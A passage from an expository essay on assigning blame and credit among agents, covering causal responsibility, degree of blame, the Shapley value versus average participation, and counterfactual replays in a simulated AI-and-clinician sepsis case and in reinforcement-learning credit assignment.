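The value function is the same on both days, because each coalition would have produced the same amount on either day. Any score calculated from v(S) alone is therefore the same too, whatever weights it uses. Do-Shapley values have the same problem if the only variables are who came in. More experiments with different coalitions wouldn't help, because they would only confirm the same table.

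To identify the cause, we need to know whose draft C used and what C would have done without it. A log of the day's work could show whose draft C used, but working out what C would have done without it requires a causal model. People may disagree about which model is right. Halpern regards this as an advantage of the definition, because they are then arguing about how the world works.

### What people could have known

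Someone can cause harm without being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the responsibility that person should have expected, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

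The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs we use. If we use the doctor's own beliefs, a doctor who didn't know that a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure has no blame for a patient's death. A lawyer might argue that we should use what the doctor ought to have known, which would make the blame high. Chockler and Halpern also point out that their definitions cannot settle moral questions, because they leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives the person had.

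### Blame for a team's poor performance

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied blame among agents who work together over many steps. They start with the team's shortfall, which is the difference between the best average reward the team could get and what it gets now. In their game, v(S) is the improvement the agents in S could make by changing their behaviour while the others carry on as before. They wanted a way of assigning blame with these properties, among others:

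- Validity: the total blame is no more than the shortfall.
- Efficiency: the total blame equals the shortfall.
- Rationality: no group gets more blame than the improvement it could make by itself.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for changing its behaviour in a way that helps the team, given what the others do.

They also kept symmetry, the null player condition and Young's monotonicity condition. The Shapley value meets all of these except rationality and performance monotonicity. An invented example shows how it can punish an agent for helping. A writer produces a text, which an editor can either correct lightly or rewrite:

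| | Editor corrects lightly | Editor rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Careless writer | 0 | 4 |
| Careful writer | 10 | 5 |

If the writer is careless, the editor does best to rewrite, but rewriting raises the editor's Shapley blame from 2 to 2.5. This blame is the average of what the editor could add by acting differently in two cases, one where the writer is careless and one where the writer is careful. An editor who corrects lightly could add 4 in the first case, by rewriting, and nothing in the second, for an average of 2. An editor who rewrites could add nothing in the first case and 5 in the second, by going back to light corrections. The average is then 2.5, and all of it is blame for not doing what would suit a better writer.

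Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method of assigning blame can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, the null player condition and performance monotonicity together. One alternative is to blame each agent for the improvement it could make alone, which is 4 for the editor who corrects lightly and 0 for the one who rewrites. But this method fails when several agents have to change together to improve the outcome. In one of the researchers' tests, four agents all chose the wrong action, and the team could succeed only if enough of them switched. The table shows the total blame in a one-step version of this test with a shortfall of 1.

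| Agents who must switch | Shapley | Banzhaf | Improvement alone | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 |

Average participation, their own method, takes each group of agents and divides the improvement the group could make equally among the members who make a difference to at least one group. It then averages these shares over all the groups. When the editor switches to rewriting, the editor's blame falls from 3 to 1, as it should. The total blame never exceeds the shortfall, but the method can leave much of the shortfall unassigned. It also guarantees a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which compares only behaviours that leave the same agents able to make a difference.

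A simulation tested for the writer-and-editor problem using one agent that steered and another that could override it but took a penalty for doing so. The second agent acted on an estimate of how often the first would steer well. Under the Shapley value, the second agent could have reduced its blame by acting on a wrong estimate. Under average participation, its blame was lowest when the estimate was correct.

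### When the agents' behaviour is uncertain

An investigator may have only an estimate of how each agent behaves. Triantafyllou and colleagues found that treating the estimate as exact typically gave an agent too much Shapley blame, and that the excess grew as the estimate became more uncertain. They compared two corrections, both of which require a set of plausible behaviours that includes the true one.

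The first calculates blame from the plausible behaviour under which the team does best. The total blame therefore cannot exceed the true shortfall, but a single agent may still get too much. The second calculates each agent's blame separately, using the plausible behaviour most favourable to that agent, so no agent can get more blame than it would if its behaviour were known. This property is called Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

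The second correction leaves more of the shortfall unassigned as the uncertainty grows. Of the methods they compared, average participation assigned blame closest to what it would have assigned with full information, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. They conclude that no single method is best.

### Replaying one history

That work divides blame for average performance, so it doesn't show what went wrong on a particular occasion. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) start from a single history in a later paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. They simulated the treatment of a patient with sepsis, in which an AI recommends a treatment at each step and a clinician can override it. In one history, the clinician accepted mechanical ventilation at step 10 and the treatment eventually failed. They asked what would have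 happened if the clinician had given drugs to raise blood pressure instead.

They replayed the history many times, keeping chance events consistent with what had actually happened. Changing the treatment at step 10 affects the patient directly, but it also changes what the AI and the clinician do later. To separate these effects, they ran replays in which the patient got the original treatment at step 10, but the AI and the clinician then acted as they would have after the other treatment.

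| Treatment at step 10 | Later actions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| original | original | 0 |
| changed | responses to the change | 0.82 |
| original | responses to the change | 0.374 |

The total effect is 0.82, of which 0.374 passes through the later actions and 0.446 comes from the change in the patient's condition.

The last step uses Shapley values to divide the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician. For each coalition S, v(S) is the effect when only the agents in S respond to the change and the others repeat their original actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this an agent-specific effect. About 26% of the 0.82 passes through the AI's responses and 19% through the clinician's own later actions. The researchers suggest that a clinician who could not have foreseen how the AI would respond might bear only 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

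They repeated the analysis for 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed treatments, each with a total effect of at least 0.8. The sum of the AI's and the clinician's separate effects differed from their combined effect by up to 95%. The Shapley values always added up to the combined effect, but the efficiency axiom guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that they divide the effect correctly. Better evidence is that the clinician's share fell to zero as the clinician came to trust the AI completely, as it should, because a clinician who never overrides the AI can't pass on any effect.

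In another simulation, a language model told two agents which objects to collect and where to deliver them. When the researchers made one agent pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions, but the method assigned it no share of the effect. Its instructions affect the outcome only if an agent acts on them, and the calculation fixes the agents' actions separately. Like the direct-effects rule in the manager and worker example, this method assigns no share to a member who affects the outcome only through others.

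### What a replay assumes about luck

Replaying a history with a different action requires an assumption about how the luck behind the actual outcome would have affected the new one. Suppose trials show that 30% of patients recover on drug 1 and 60% on drug 2. A patient took drug 1 and did not recover. The chance that drug 2 would have worked depends on how many of the patients who don't recover on drug 1 would have recovered on drug 2. No trial can measure this, because nobody can take only drug 1 and only drug 2 on the same occasion.

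| Assumption | Chance that drug 2 would have worked |
|---|---|
| Everyone who recovers on drug 1 would also recover on drug 2 | 43% |
| Recovery on one drug is unrelated to recovery on the other | 60% |
| Nobody would recover on both | 86% |

Out of 100 patients, 70 do not recover on drug 1. All three assumptions fit the trials perfectly, but the number of these 70 who would recover on drug 2 ranges from 30 (43%) under the first assumption to 60 (86%) under the third.

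Triantafyllou and colleagues use the first kind of assumption, which they call noise monotonicity. Under this assumption, the possible outcomes have an order, and better luck never leads to a lower outcome, whatever the agents do. They also assume that the sources of luck at different points in the history are independent. Together these assumptions give each replay a definite probability. The results for sepsis were similar when they tried five other orders, but that doesn't test whether any such order exists. They suggest that future work could report a range, which in the drug example would be 43% to 86%.

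### Skill and luck

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use replays to train a single agent. The players are the actions the agent took in one run. To value a coalition, they replace its actions with ones drawn from a baseline policy and record how much the reward falls. The replay keeps the original luck wherever the situation and action still match the original run, and draws new luck everywhere else. Drawing new luck is the second assumption in the drug example, so their method and the sepsis method would give different answers about that patient.

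Their main test has two branches, which a short example can represent. An agent first chooses between an exam and a lottery, and later takes a final action. In the exam, one of two final actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. In the lottery, a coin flip settles the reward as soon as the agent enters, and the final action makes no difference. If the baseline policy chooses at random, the credits are:

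| Run | First choice | Final action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the exam | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Won the lottery | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lost the lottery | −0.25 | 0 |

On average, the final action gets credit only when it involved skill. Choosing the lottery gets credit after a win and an equal penalty after a loss, so its average credit is zero.

For a single run, this separation depends on the assumption about luck. Suppose the coin flip came after the final action. The replay would flip a new coin each time it changed that action, even though the action doesn't affect the coin. The final action would then get a credit of 0.19 for a win and −0.19 for a loss. Its average credit would still be zero, which is enough for training, but someone investigating one win would see credit for an irrelevant action.

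In a 100-step version of the test with moderate noise in the rewards, the method learned to choose the skill branch more reliably than every other method tested. Without noise, several of the others did as well or better. Even one replay per run doubles the number of simulated steps.

The credits also depend on the baseline policy. Li and colleagues analysed a 13-step run in which an agent collects a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. With a baseline that acts at random, nearly every step before the door opened got similar credit. With a baseline that walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the credit went to getting the key and opening the door. The steps after the door got almost nothing, because the baseline would have taken them anyway.

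### Is a fair division a causal finding?

In the exam example, replacing only the final action lowers the expected reward by 0.5. If the first choice has already been replaced, replacing the final action lowers it by another 0.25. Both figures are causal effects, given the assumptions about luck and the baseline. The final action's credit of 0.375 is their average, and no replay could show that the two effects deserve equal weight. In the sepsis case, the 0.374 that passes through later actions is a causal effect within the model, but how it is divided between the AI and the clinician also depends on a rule for sharing.

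Li and colleagues prove that their credits meet four criteria for causal credit. For example, an action that had no effect must get zero, and an action with a larger effect must get more. These requirements are reasonable, but as the paper summarises them, they don't determine the amounts, because doubling every credit would still satisfy all four.
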